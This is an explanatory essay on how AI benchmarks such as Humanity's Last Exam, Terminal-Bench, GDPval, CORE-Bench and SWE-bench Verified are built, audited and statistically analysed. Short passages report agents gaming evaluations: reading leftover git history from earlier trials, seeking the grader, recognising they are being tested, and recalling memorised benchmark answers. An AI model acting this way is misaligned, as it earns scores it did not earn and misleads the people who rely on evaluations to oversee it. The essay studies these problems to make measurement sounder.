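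The first release of Humanity's Last Exam had 2,700 public questions. The organisers then paid people to report errors, and looked for questions that a model could answer with web search but not without it. They removed those that were easy to find online, filled some of the gaps from a backup pool, and settled on 2,500 questions in April 2025, according to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*. Scores hardly changed after these revisions.

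Errors remained a problem. Outside experts audited the questions 300 at a time, and the original contributors could reply to their objections. Phan and colleagues ultimately estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers, and with about 18% of those in biology, chemistry and health. Counting every answer that at least one reviewer disputed would raise the figure for those sciences to 25%. Another reviewer sometimes resolved an objection by finding an old paper that supported the answer. Disagreement therefore does not always mean that an answer is wrong, but it makes the highest achievable score uncertain.

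| Model at launch | Used as a filter? | Score on HLE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text-only questions) | No | 8.5% |
| o3-mini (text-only questions) | No | 13.4% |

Phan and colleagues say these low scores are "partially by design". The models used to filter the questions still score above zero because their answers vary between runs. If a model gets a question right 30% of the time, the question has a 70% chance of passing a single check against that model, and the model may get it right on the next run.

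The two models with the highest scores weren't used to filter the questions, as you would expect if filtering puts the models used for it at a disadvantage. But the table doesn't show how much of o3-mini's lead over o1 comes from the filter and how much from ability. Grok 2 wasn't used as a filter either and still came second to last, so questions that one company's models get wrong seem to be hard for other companies' models too.

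By late 2026 the top score on the Scale Labs leaderboard was 54.8%. The organisers had been cleaning up a separate copy of the benchmark, HLE-Rolling, and in September 2026 they replaced some of its easy questions with harder ones they had held back.

HLE-Diamond is a smaller version of HLE that the makers cleaned up with help from research communities. It has 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Of these, 272 (27%) include images, compared with about 14% in HLE. Artificial Analysis gives models that can't read images only the text of those questions and still grades them on all 1,000. Such a model would score 72.8% if it answered every text-only question correctly, plus whatever it gained by guessing on the rest. Artificial Analysis warns against comparing HLE-Diamond scores with its older HLE results, which used only text-only questions.

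### Terminal-Bench, from 1.0 to 4.0

Each test case in Terminal-Bench includes a container (an isolated copy of a computer system, set up for the task), a solution that a person has verified, and tests that check the state of the container after the agent finishes. Snorkel AI, a data company that contributes test cases, lists the versions so far.

| Version | Released | Test cases | What changed |
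|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | First release |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Harder, curated set |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | Fixes to 28 test cases |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | New set of test cases |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | 8 removed, others fixed |

Over 100 people contributed to or reviewed version 3.0. A proposed test case goes through automatic checks, an LLM judge, trial runs and several human reviewers, who look for instructions that don't match the tests. The trial runs include the reference solution, strong agents making an honest attempt, and agents that try to cheat. The tests run in a separate container from the agent, which makes it harder for the agent to tamper with them. This also lets the team correct a faulty test and regrade the saved files without paying for another run.

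Terminal-Bench built version 3.0 because scores on version 2.1 had bunched together. The six models its team compared scored between 74.6% and 83.8% on version 2.1, and between 14.3% and 33.8% on version 3.0. The gap between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 grew from 4.9 points to 12.7. Grok 4.5, which had been second by less than a point over two other models, dropped to fourth. The tasks in version 3.0 are both harder and more varied, so either difference may explain the change in order.

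In version 4.0, released a month later, the Terminal-Bench team removed two test cases because models refused to do them, two because their solutions were public, two because of unresolved quality or compatibility problems, and two because they had become too easy. For the last two, the team used the gentler kind of filter, which removes a test case only if every model in the latest generation, large or small, solved it five times out of five. Removing just these two would lower the score of a model that had solved 25 of the 74 test cases, including both easy ones, from 33.8% to 31.9%, even though its abilities had not changed.

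Removing test cases that models refuse tends to raise scores instead, and so does the new time limit of eight hours per test case, which the leading models rarely or never use up. Versions 3.0 and 4.0 are different tests, so their scores are not directly comparable.

The team therefore adopted three-part version numbers. If the first number changes, users have to run the models again. If the second changes, they only have to regrade the saved results, and if the third changes, old scores still hold. A benchmark has fixed contents, so strictly speaking each new set of test cases is a new benchmark with the old name.

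### GDPval

Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI began by choosing occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they took the occupations with the highest total pay among those in which at least 60% of the work is digital. To estimate that share, they used GPT-4o to classify job duties from a US government database as digital or not, and weighted the duties by importance, relevance and frequency. The 44 occupations they selected together earn about $3 trillion a year.

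The researchers then hired professionals with an average of 14 years of experience. Each wrote requests based on their own past work, attached the files needed, and supplied a finished piece of work. A request takes a professional seven hours on average. At least three people reviewed each request, with an average of five. GDPval's reviewers rated how well each request represented the occupation, whereas HLE chose questions because models failed on them.

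The researchers targeted well-paid digital work, then collected 30 test cases from each occupation, so a small occupation counts as much as a large one. Within each occupation, the experts chose which test cases to submit and classified them against the list of official duties so that the researchers could check how well the cases covered those duties.

Other professionals from the same occupation graded the 220 public test cases by ranking unlabelled pieces of work. Every model did each job three times and three people graded each result, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The grading wasn't perfectly blind, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

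The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with the human work. Ties count in the model's favour, so a model exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50%. If a fifth of comparisons were ties, it would score 60%.

Appearance also affects the result. Claude did especially well on layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its files by viewing them as images, and gave it some other advice on tidiness, its win rate rose by 5 points. Professionals care about presentation, so it's reasonable to count it, but the win rate doesn't separate accuracy from presentation. GDPval also gives the model all the background it needs in the prompt. Real assignments are often vaguer, and the paper reports that models did worse with less context.

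### Why some benchmarks catch on

Wei calls an eval successful if breakthrough papers use it and researchers trust it. Typically, a well-known paper uses the eval to report a big, easily understood advance, such as solving grade-school maths problems. He thinks most unsuccessful evals have at least one of seven flaws: they have too few examples (he recommends at least 1,000), contain too many errors, lack a single headline number, take too much work to run, test something researchers don't care about, grade unreliably, or become too easy too soon.

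Wei stopped using Natural Questions, a question-answering benchmark, when GPT-4's answers were being marked wrong more often because of mistakes in the answer key than because of mistakes by the model. He also thinks people who make benchmarks have to promote them. He offers to run his evals on other people's models, and advises persuading managers, who can ask their staff to use the evals.

All three benchmarks have a headline number. They do less well on some of his other points.

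| | HLE | Terminal-Bench | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 2,500 | 66 in version 4.0 | 1,320, with 220 public |
| Reliability | Experts dispute an estimated 15.4% of answers | 28 test cases fixed in version 2.1 and 19 in version 4.0 | Two expert graders agree 71% of the time |
| Work to run | One answer per question, with an LLM judge | A container for each test case and up to eight hours | Over an hour of a professional's time per comparison |
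| Best scores | 13.4% at launch, 54.8% by late 2026 | 83.8% on version 2.1, 34.4% on version 3.0 | 47.6% wins or ties at launch |

HLE fits Wei's account best because it is large and simple to run, and it did not become too easy within months. *Nature* published it in January 2026 as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), and HLE-Diamond now makes up 10% of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. The disputed answers have not stopped people from using it, but they will matter more as scores rise, because errors in the answer key could account for most of a model's failures at a score of 80%, compared with few at 13%.

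Terminal-Bench fits the list less well. It has less than a tenth of the test cases Wei recommends, and it can be expensive to run. The Snorkel AI leaderboard lists one run that used 21.6 billion tokens and cost about $9,600. Yet Anthropic adopted it almost at once. Four days after the benchmark's launch, Terminal-Bench (2025) reported that it was one of seven benchmarks on the Claude 4 model card, where Claude Opus 4's score of 43.2% was both a record for the benchmark and the lowest score on the card. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), written by a contributor with an interest in the benchmark's success, calls it one of the benchmarks most widely reported in new models' documentation.

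A likely explanation is in Wei's essay, where he writes that an eval's subject determines how many people will care about it, and that interest in coding benchmarks grew once coding products had succeeded. AI companies were competing to sell coding agents in 2025, so a test of agents at work in a terminal was worth the effort. Wei's threshold of 1,000 examples also comes from experience with short questions, which are much quicker to write and run than a job that can take hours. Three cases aren't enough to show which criteria matter most, but here the subject seems to have mattered more than either size or convenience.

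When a benchmark is too much work to run, people may build an easier version that measures something different, as happened with GDPval. Its makers also trained an automatic grader, which agreed with human experts 66% of the time, but they don't consider it a full substitute for them. Artificial Analysis took the 220 public test cases and built its own version, GDPval-AA, in which LLM judges compare the work of two models. This is far cheaper, and GDPval-AA was part of the Intelligence Index until version 5.0 dropped it. But its ratings are relative to other models, with one DeepSeek model fixed at 1600 points. They can show which model does better work, but not how that work compares with a professional's, which GDPval was designed to measure.

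## Checking that the scores mean what they claim

A benchmark score can mislead in two ways. The test cases or graders may be broken, so that good work fails or bad work passes. Or they may work as designed but measure something other than the ability the benchmark is named for. For example, GDPval-AA could grade every comparison correctly and still not show how a model compares with a professional. It makes sense to check for broken cases and graders first, because the scores they produce are poor evidence of any ability.

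### Five checks for broken cases

| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Run the reference solution | Cases that nobody can pass, and graders that reject the intended answer | Graders that reject other correct answers |
| Run an agent that does nothing | Graders that pass empty work | Graders that pass work that is wrong but not empty |
| Read transcripts | Unfair failures, shortcuts and unclear instructions | Faults in the trials nobody read |
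| Have experts re-answer a sample | Wrong official answers and ambiguous questions | Rare errors, and mistakes that experts share |
| Inspect cases that every model fails | Impossible cases and over-strict graders | Graders that are too lenient |

Code can run the reference solution and the do-nothing agent on every test case, so both checks take little effort. The do-nothing agent sometimes succeeds. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, by the Holistic Agent Leaderboard team, mentions that τ-bench used to count empty responses as successes. Judging by the benchmark's scoring rule, this could happen when the policy forbids what the customer wants. The correct final database may then be the same as the starting one, which an agent that does nothing leaves unchanged. If the customer doesn't need any particular information either, the agent passes both the database check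 and the information check. If 10 of 50 cases worked like this, an agent that did nothing would score 20%.

Reading transcripts takes longer, but Anthropic doesn't take a score at face value until someone has looked into the details of the eval and read some of them. Failures should seem fair, meaning that a reader can see what the agent got wrong and why. Transcripts also show passes that the agent didn't earn. In some of Anthropic's internal evals, Claude gained an unfair advantage by looking at the git history (the record of changes to the code) left by earlier trials. The grader may have worked perfectly in those trials, but they should have started from a clean copy.

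Reading only the failures biases the result, because every correction turns a fail into a pass and the score can only go up. A reviewer who also reads a random sample of passes may find some that should have been fails.

Experts who re-answer a benchmark's questions should do so before seeing the official answers, because it is easy to agree with a plausible answer once you have seen it. The disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam show why this check is worth doing.

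Cases that every model fails are the most important to check, especially once scores are high, because faulty cases then make up more of the remaining failures. If one case in a hundred is impossible, a perfect agent scores 99%, so the suite can't confirm that any agent is more reliable than that.

### CORE-Bench, from 42% to 95%

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce published research in computer science, social science and medicine. The agent gets a paper's code and data and must install the software, run it and answer questions about the results. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard team tested Claude Opus 4.5 with its own scaffold, CORE-Agent, and reported a score of 42%. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then told the team that the model did far better in Claude Code and that some of the grading was wrong.

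The team spent three days checking his results. With Claude Code, Opus 4.5 scored 78% under the original grading and 95% after the team repaired the grading. Anthropic's guide presents this mainly as a warning about faulty grading, but about two-thirds of the total rise came from changing the scaffold.

The new scaffold didn't help every model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 44% to 62%, but Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points lower in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may help weaker models and hinder stronger ones.

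Some of the grading errors came from the rule for accepting answers. The benchmark's makers had run each paper's code three times by hand, and they accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, the range in which another run would probably land. When code gives exactly the same result every time, the three runs have no spread, so the interval shrinks to a single number and the grader rejects tiny differences. Anthropic gives the example of an answer of 96.12 that lost marks because the expected answer was 96.124991….

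Eight other test cases had instructions with more than one valid interpretation. The team read Opus 4.5's answers to these cases and marked them all correct. It removed another case because the paper's code had to download a dataset from a web address that no longer worked.

Nobody had noticed these faults when the best agents scored about 20%. They mattered more once an agent could finish the work, often by a correct method that the makers hadn't expected. The team thinks that automatic grading was good enough for the first 80% of the benchmark, but that people had to check the rest.

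The repaired score is hard to compare with older ones because the team graded one strong agent's answers by hand and the other agents' answers only with code. Princeton HAL's leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, now mentions the manual scoring and says the benchmark is solved. The team could compare agents more fairly on a private test set of other papers, which it had planned to use once an agent passed 80%.

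### Penalised for following instructions

The grading errors in CORE-Bench made a strong agent look weaker. METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, found faults in its own test cases that also favoured some models over others. According to Anthropic, agents in several of these cases were told to optimise something until it reached a stated score, but the grader passed only scores above it, so an agent that stopped at the target, as instructed, failed. Claude lost points this way, while models that ignored the stated goal did better.

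The grader made the same mistake every time, so more trials would not have solved this. The score partly measured how readily a model disregards its instructions, whereas most users want a model that follows them.

METR released a revised suite in January 2026, with 31 test cases that would take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. It also changed or removed some older cases, which generally had confusing descriptions, scoring errors, or easy ways for an agent to score well without doing the work (METR, 2026).

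### SWE-bench Verified

Experts reviewed SWE-bench Verified twice, and the second review found many faults that the first had missed.

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, is built from problems that developers had already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the original description of each problem and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code without seeing the tests. To pass, the change must make certain failing tests succeed without breaking any tests that already passed.

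The tests in SWE-bench came with the developers' own fix for each problem, so they sometimes rejected other fixes that were just as good. Some problem descriptions were also too vague, and some tests could fail because of how the computer was set up. OpenAI therefore had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents this subset as a more reliable test. Reliability also mattered for safety, because OpenAI used models' ability to do software work on their own to assess how risky they were. A test that rejects correct fixes could make a model look less capable, and so less risky, than it is.

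SWE-bench Verified scores became a standard part of model announcements. By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the benchmark caused the slowdown, OpenAI took the 138 problems that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) had serious faults.

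| Fault | Share of the 138 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests demand one particular implementation | 35.5% (49) | The tests load a function called get_annotation, but the description never mentions that name |
| The tests check things the description leaves out | 18.8% (26) | The original change fixed three problems and the tests cover all three, but the description covers only one |
| Other faults | 5.1% (7) | |

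The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 problems the engineers examined, not the whole benchmark. o3 had struggled with all of them, and faults are more likely in such problems. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the full 500, which is a minimum because the audit didn't cover the other 362. The audit was also unlikely to find tests that are too lenient. Models tend to pass tests that accept bad fixes, so problems with such tests would probably not have been among the 138.

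A model that solved every problem except the 82 would score 83.6%, less than three points above the record at the time. But OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called edit_only that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it had learned in training roughly which version of the software introduced the setting. A model trained on the answer could therefore pass tests that an engineer's good fix could fail.

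OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified because, it said, the tests reject some correct solutions and the benchmark is contaminated. All the leading models it tested could recall details of some problems or their solutions. It concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training, and recommended SWE-bench Pro for the time being. OpenAI competes with the other companies that report these scores, but it published examples of the faults that anyone can check.

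Other organisations have responded differently. The research group Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still runs it, using the 484 problems it has validated on its own systems, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. Cognition, which makes coding agents, built a new benchmark, FrontierCode, with more than 20 open-source developers, who spent over 40 hours on each test case. *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that the benchmark's rate of false positives, meaning bad work that passes, is 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's. The figure is Cognition's own, but it concerns the kind of error that OpenAI's audit was least likely to find.

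### What a working test measures

Once the test cases and graders work, evaluators still have to check what the score is evidence of. Construct validity is how well a score supports a claim about the ability it is said to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers wanted to test things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality.

A benchmark score can support one claim about a model better than another. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) consider the benchmark GSM8K a generally valid measure of how well models solve grade-school maths word problems. GSM8K's makers also present it as a way to study informal reasoning, but the evidence for that claim is weaker because a model can also fail by misreading a question or getting the arithmetic wrong.

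A measure's name can lead readers to a stronger claim than its scores support. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's "time horizon" as the length of task at which it is predicted to succeed with a given reliability, such as half the time. Task length is measured by the time a human expert would need. Many readers take a four-hour time horizon to mean that the agent can work alone for four hours, a misunderstanding METR (2026) has tried to correct. Agents usually finish the tasks they can solve much faster than people do.

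Researchers distinguish several kinds of evidence for construct validity, four of which are especially useful here.

**Content validity** is how well the test cases cover the important parts of an ability. Anthropic gives the example of Qodo, a code review startup that was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its evals gave the model only one attempt at each coding problem, which missed the model's improvement on longer and more complex work. Similarly, SWE-bench Verified covers only 12 Python projects, so its scores are weak evidence of programming ability in other languages.

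**Predictive validity** is how well a score predicts performance outside the test. Bean and colleagues point to AIME, a maths exam that students sit without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers. CORE-Bench only includes papers whose code runs in under 45 minutes and asks for only some of each paper's results, so a model that scores 95% may do worse at reproducing whole papers.

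To check the predictive validity of its refund suite, the shop could score several versions of its agent, let each serve some real customers, and see whether the versions with higher scores also handle more refunds correctly.

Models may also behave differently in a test because they recognise it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in 96% of runs of one AISI pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Models may even look for the grader. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found this with OpenAI agents, many of which had been given impossible test cases by mistake.

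**Convergent validity** is agreement with other tests of the same ability. If two teams each write a suite for refund agents, the suites should rank the agents in a similar order. But when Cao, Driouich and Thomas re-graded τ-bench more strictly, the order of two models in the online shop reversed. Anyone who wants to say which model is better at customer service has to decide which grading is closer to what they mean by good customer service.

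**Discriminant validity** means that the score doesn't depend too much on abilities the test isn't supposed to measure. Some benchmarks require answers in a strict format such as JSON, a standard way to structure data. A model that reasons correctly but leaves out a bracket fails, so the "reasoning" score partly measures formatting. Bean and colleagues advise benchmark makers to test formatting separately and to allow retries. METR's faulty cases had a worse version of the same problem.

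Correlations between tests can help check both convergent and discriminant validity. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 means they have no straight-line relationship. Suppose several agents' scores on the refund suite have a correlation of 0.9 with their scores on another refund suite, but only 0.3 with their scores on a test of reading long documents. This suggests that the suite measures something specific to refunds. If both correlations were 0.9, the suite might mostly show which agents can read a long policy.

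A high correlation isn't conclusive, though, because strong models tend to be good at many things. The shop could learn more by shortening the policy document, without changing the rules that matter for the test cases, and rerunning the suite. If the scores rise sharply, reading was a large part of what the suite measured.

### How often researchers check

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks to see how well their makers had dealt with such questions. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and searched the titles and abstracts for "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 papers. They used GPT-4o mini to remove most of the irrelevant ones, and 29 experts went through the remaining 522 by hand and kept 445.

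One expert answered a set of questions about each paper. To measure consistency, the researchers had a second expert review a random sample of 46 papers. Agreement averaged 0.524 on the Brennan–Prediger kappa, which corrects for chance like Cohen's kappa but assumes that a person answering at random would pick every option equally often. A score of 0.524 means that the two experts gave the same answer about 76% of the time on a yes-or-no question, or about 64% of the time on a question with four options. That is moderate agreement, so small differences between the review's percentages don't mean much.

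| What the benchmark's makers did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared it with benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Made a comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Chose at least some test cases at random | 17.1% |
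| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Fewer than a third of the papers compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting, which would help a reader judge predictive validity. Under 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Convenience sampling was the only sampling method for 12.3% of the benchmarks, and another 27.0% used it for some of their test cases.

Of the 445 benchmarks reviewed in *Measuring what Matters*, 78.2% gave a definition of the ability they test. The reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, meaning that the ability, such as "harmlessness", had many possible definitions or no clear one. The paper's recommendations shorten this to 47.8% of benchmarks, but the figure covers only those that gave a definition. Out of all 445, about 37% had a contested definition, 22% had none, and 41% had a widely accepted one.

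The 16.0% is probably more reliable than the 47.8%, because a reader can check a paper for error bars or a statistical test but has to judge whether a definition is contested. Bean and colleagues also report that nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area, but they looked at so many aspects of each benchmark that few could do well on all of them. A benchmark can also be valid even if its makers never wrote a justification, and a written justification can be wrong.

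How the researchers chose papers limits what the review can show. A keyword search can miss benchmarks whose makers called them a test, a dataset or an evaluation suite. The researchers looked only at conference papers, so they left out benchmarks published in specialist journals, such as medical ones, and those that companies publish on their own websites, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. They also excluded benchmarks that need audio, and GPT-4o mini may have wrongly rejected some papers that no person checked.

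The sample also ends in 2024, so it doesn't include Humanity's Last Exam, Terminal-Bench or GDPval, which all came out in 2025. The review therefore can't show whether benchmark makers have become more careful since 2024.

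## How many test cases and how many runs are needed

A score depends partly on luck even when every test case is valid and every grade is right. Suppose the shop runs two agents once each on the same 50 refund cases. Agent A passes 40 (80%) and agent B passes 35 (70%). Agent A may be better, or the 10-point gap may be due to chance.

### Which cases, and how each trial went

Luck affects the result in two ways. The shop happened to pick these 50 cases, and a different 50 might have suited B better. Each agent's behaviour also varies from trial to trial, so A might fail tomorrow on a case it passed today.

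Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two in a formula for the variance of an average score:

variance = (V + R/K) / n

n is the number of cases and K is the number of trials per case. V measures how much the agent's true success rate differs from case to case, and R measures how much single trials vary around those rates. More trials per case shrink R/K but don't change V. With a thousand trials per case, the shop would know almost exactly how A does on these 50 cases, but not whether the cases are typical.

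In one of Miller's examples, success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so V = 1/12 and R = 1/6. The table applies those values to four designs. The standard error, the square root of the variance, is the typical size of the chance error in a score.

| Cases | Trials per case | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 7.1 points |
| 50 | 4 | 5.0 points |
| 50 | Unlimited | 4.1 points |
| 200 | 1 | 3.5 points |

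Running four trials on each of 50 cases takes about as much computing as running one trial on each of 200, but it leaves a larger error. The error would still be larger even with unlimited trials on the 50 cases. Repeated trials are still often worthwhile, because nobody has to write new cases for them.

Whether the choice of test questions adds uncertainty to a result depends on what the eval is meant to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from NIST, the US government's standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without differing clearly in generalized accuracy. A regression suite checks particular cases, so only random variation between runs matters. Anyone who wants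 to predict how an agent will treat next month's customers needs generalized accuracy, which has wider error bars.

How much each kind of luck matters depends on the task. NIST compares two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On questions about whether an argument is logically valid, they were less consistent on each question and their scores varied less from question to question, so repeated trials help more there.

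Turning down a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, reduces the luck in individual trials, but Miller advises against it unless the product will run at that setting. At zero temperature, a model may always get right a true-or-false question it used to get right 60% of the time, and always get wrong one it used to get right 40% of the time. In his example, R falls to zero but V rises from 1/12 to 1/4. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found a similar shift in real data. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, most of the variation came from individual trials at a temperature of 0.8 and from the choice of questions at 0.2, but the total was about the same. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, some randomness remains even at zero temperature, for instance because of how providers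 process requests in batches.

### The error bar on one score

With one trial per case, the standard error of a pass rate p over n cases is √(p(1 − p)/n). For agent A that is √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or 5.7 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, so A's interval is about 69% to 91%. If the shop repeated the test many times with new cases, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The error shrinks with the square root of n, so halving the interval takes four times as many cases.

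If the shop runs several trials per case, it should average the trials for each case first, then divide the standard deviation of those 50 averages by √50 to get the standard error. Treating four trials on each of 50 cases as 200 independent results would make the standard error too small.

The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which is only an approximation here. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the approximation for large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested it on thousands of simulated evals with known true success rates. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall was larger with fewer questions. The bootstrap, a popular alternative that resamples the results, also gave intervals that were too narrow.

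Bowyer and colleagues recommend a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For agent A, the Wilson interval is 67% to 89%, close to the ordinary formula's 69% to 91%. The choice of formula matters much more when scores are near 0% or 100%. If an agent passes all 50 cases, the ordinary formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, which implies that the agent can never fail. The Wilson interval is 93% to 100%. Regression suites usually have scores like this, so a team that puts error bars on them should avoid the ordinary formula.

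Miller's formulas are for evals with many questions, so the two papers conflict less than they seem to. Bowyer and colleagues deliberately don't give an exact number of cases above which the normal approximation is safe. Their alternatives work about as well as the approximation on large sets, and standard software includes them, so there is little reason to use anything else for a single pass rate.

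### Comparing two agents on the same cases

If A and B had run on separate samples of cases, the standard error of the gap would be √(0.8 × 0.2/50 + 0.7 × 0.3/50), or 8.6 points. The 95% interval for A's lead would run from about −7 to +27 points, so B could still be the better agent.

But both agents ran on the same cases, and a case that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Comparing their results case by case takes this into account.

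| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 33 | 7 | 40 |
| A fails | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 35 | 15 | 50 |

Agent A's score minus agent B's is +1 on seven cases, −1 on two and 0 on the other 41. The variance of these differences is the share of cases on which the agents disagree minus the square of the gap between their mean scores, or 9/50 − 0.1² = 0.17. The standard error is √(0.17/50), or 5.8 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −1 to +21 points. Pairing makes the interval a third narrower with no extra trials.

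Nine disagreements are few for a normal approximation, so the shop should also use the exact form of McNemar's test. If the agents were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. Nine tosses split 7 to 2 or more unevenly, in either direction, 18% of the time, so the p-value is 0.18, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. This doesn't show that the agents are equal. If the shop has to choose one today and they cost the same, it should choose A without claiming that A is better.

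Leaderboards seldom include the case-by-case results needed for this calculation. Wang compared over 100,000 pairs of models and offers a rule of thumb that, on many evals, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score. In the shop example, the two standard errors are close, at 5.8 and 5.7 points. Terminal-Bench 3.0 has 74 test cases and a best score of about 34%, so the rule gives a standard error of 5.5 points. With one trial per case, two leading models would have to differ by about 11 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

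Running more trials per case reduces this figure, often by a lot. Models with similar scores tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so comparing them question by question removes much of the random variation that comes from the choice of questions. What remains is mostly variation between individual trials, which more trials average out. HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, shows how more trials reduce the smallest gap that counts as statistically significant when models score around 50%.

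| Method | Smallest significant gap on HumanEval |
|---|---|
| Separate samples, one trial per case | 11 points |
| Separate samples, many trials | 8 points |
| Paired, one trial per case | 8 points |
| Paired, many trials | 2 to 4 points |

Repeated trials help more when comparing similar models than when measuring one model. Wang tested only evals that grade answers as right or wrong, so the benefit may differ for other evals, such as one that grades tone with a rubric.

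Error bars that reflect only repeated trials on the same questions are too narrow to support claims about a general ability, and Wang criticises Terminal-Bench's published error bars for this. Such error bars can still support the more limited claim that one agent is better than another on those particular questions.

### How many cases to collect

Before writing more cases, the shop can work out how many it needs. Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a real gap of a given size, and researchers often aim for 80%. With one trial per case, Miller's formula for paired comparisons becomes

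n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − g²) / g²

where g is the true gap and d is the share of cases on which the agents disagree. The 1.96 sets the significance threshold at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. For a 10-point gap with 18% disagreement, as in the shop's results, n is 7.85 × 0.17/0.01, or about 134. With only 50 cases, the shop had roughly a 40% chance of detecting a real gap of that size.

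| True gap | 12% disagreement | 18% disagreement | 30% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 87 cases | 134 cases | 228 cases |
| 5 points | 370 cases | 560 cases | 930 cases |
| 3 points | 1,040 cases | 1,560 cases | 2,610 cases |

The size of the gap matters most because the formula divides by its square. Two versions of one agent may get different results less often than agents from different companies, so a team testing its own changes can often use fewer cases. Running more trials per case also reduces the number of cases needed. If random variation between trials accounted for half of the 0.17, five trials per case would cut the number needed to detect a 10-point gap from 134 to about 80.

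In his example, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions, and he suggests that new evals have at least 1,000, the same minimum Wei recommends. The 969 should be 727, because his assumptions imply a variance of 1/12 instead of the 1/9 he uses. But the example also assumes that individual trials involve no luck, which helps explain why the shop needs about twice as many.

### Cases that resemble each other

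All these formulas assume the cases are independent. Many benchmarks break this assumption by asking several questions about one passage or making variants of one problem. If an agent misunderstands the passage, it may get every question about it wrong.

Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors. For every pair of cases in the same group, the formula multiplies together the two cases' differences from the average score. It adds up these products, counting each pair twice, divides by n² and adds the result to the ordinary variance of the average score. When cases in a group tend to pass or fail together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. With real results from Anthropic's models, the standard error tripled from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages,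 it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. To compare two agents, the shop would apply the correction to the differences between their scores on each case.

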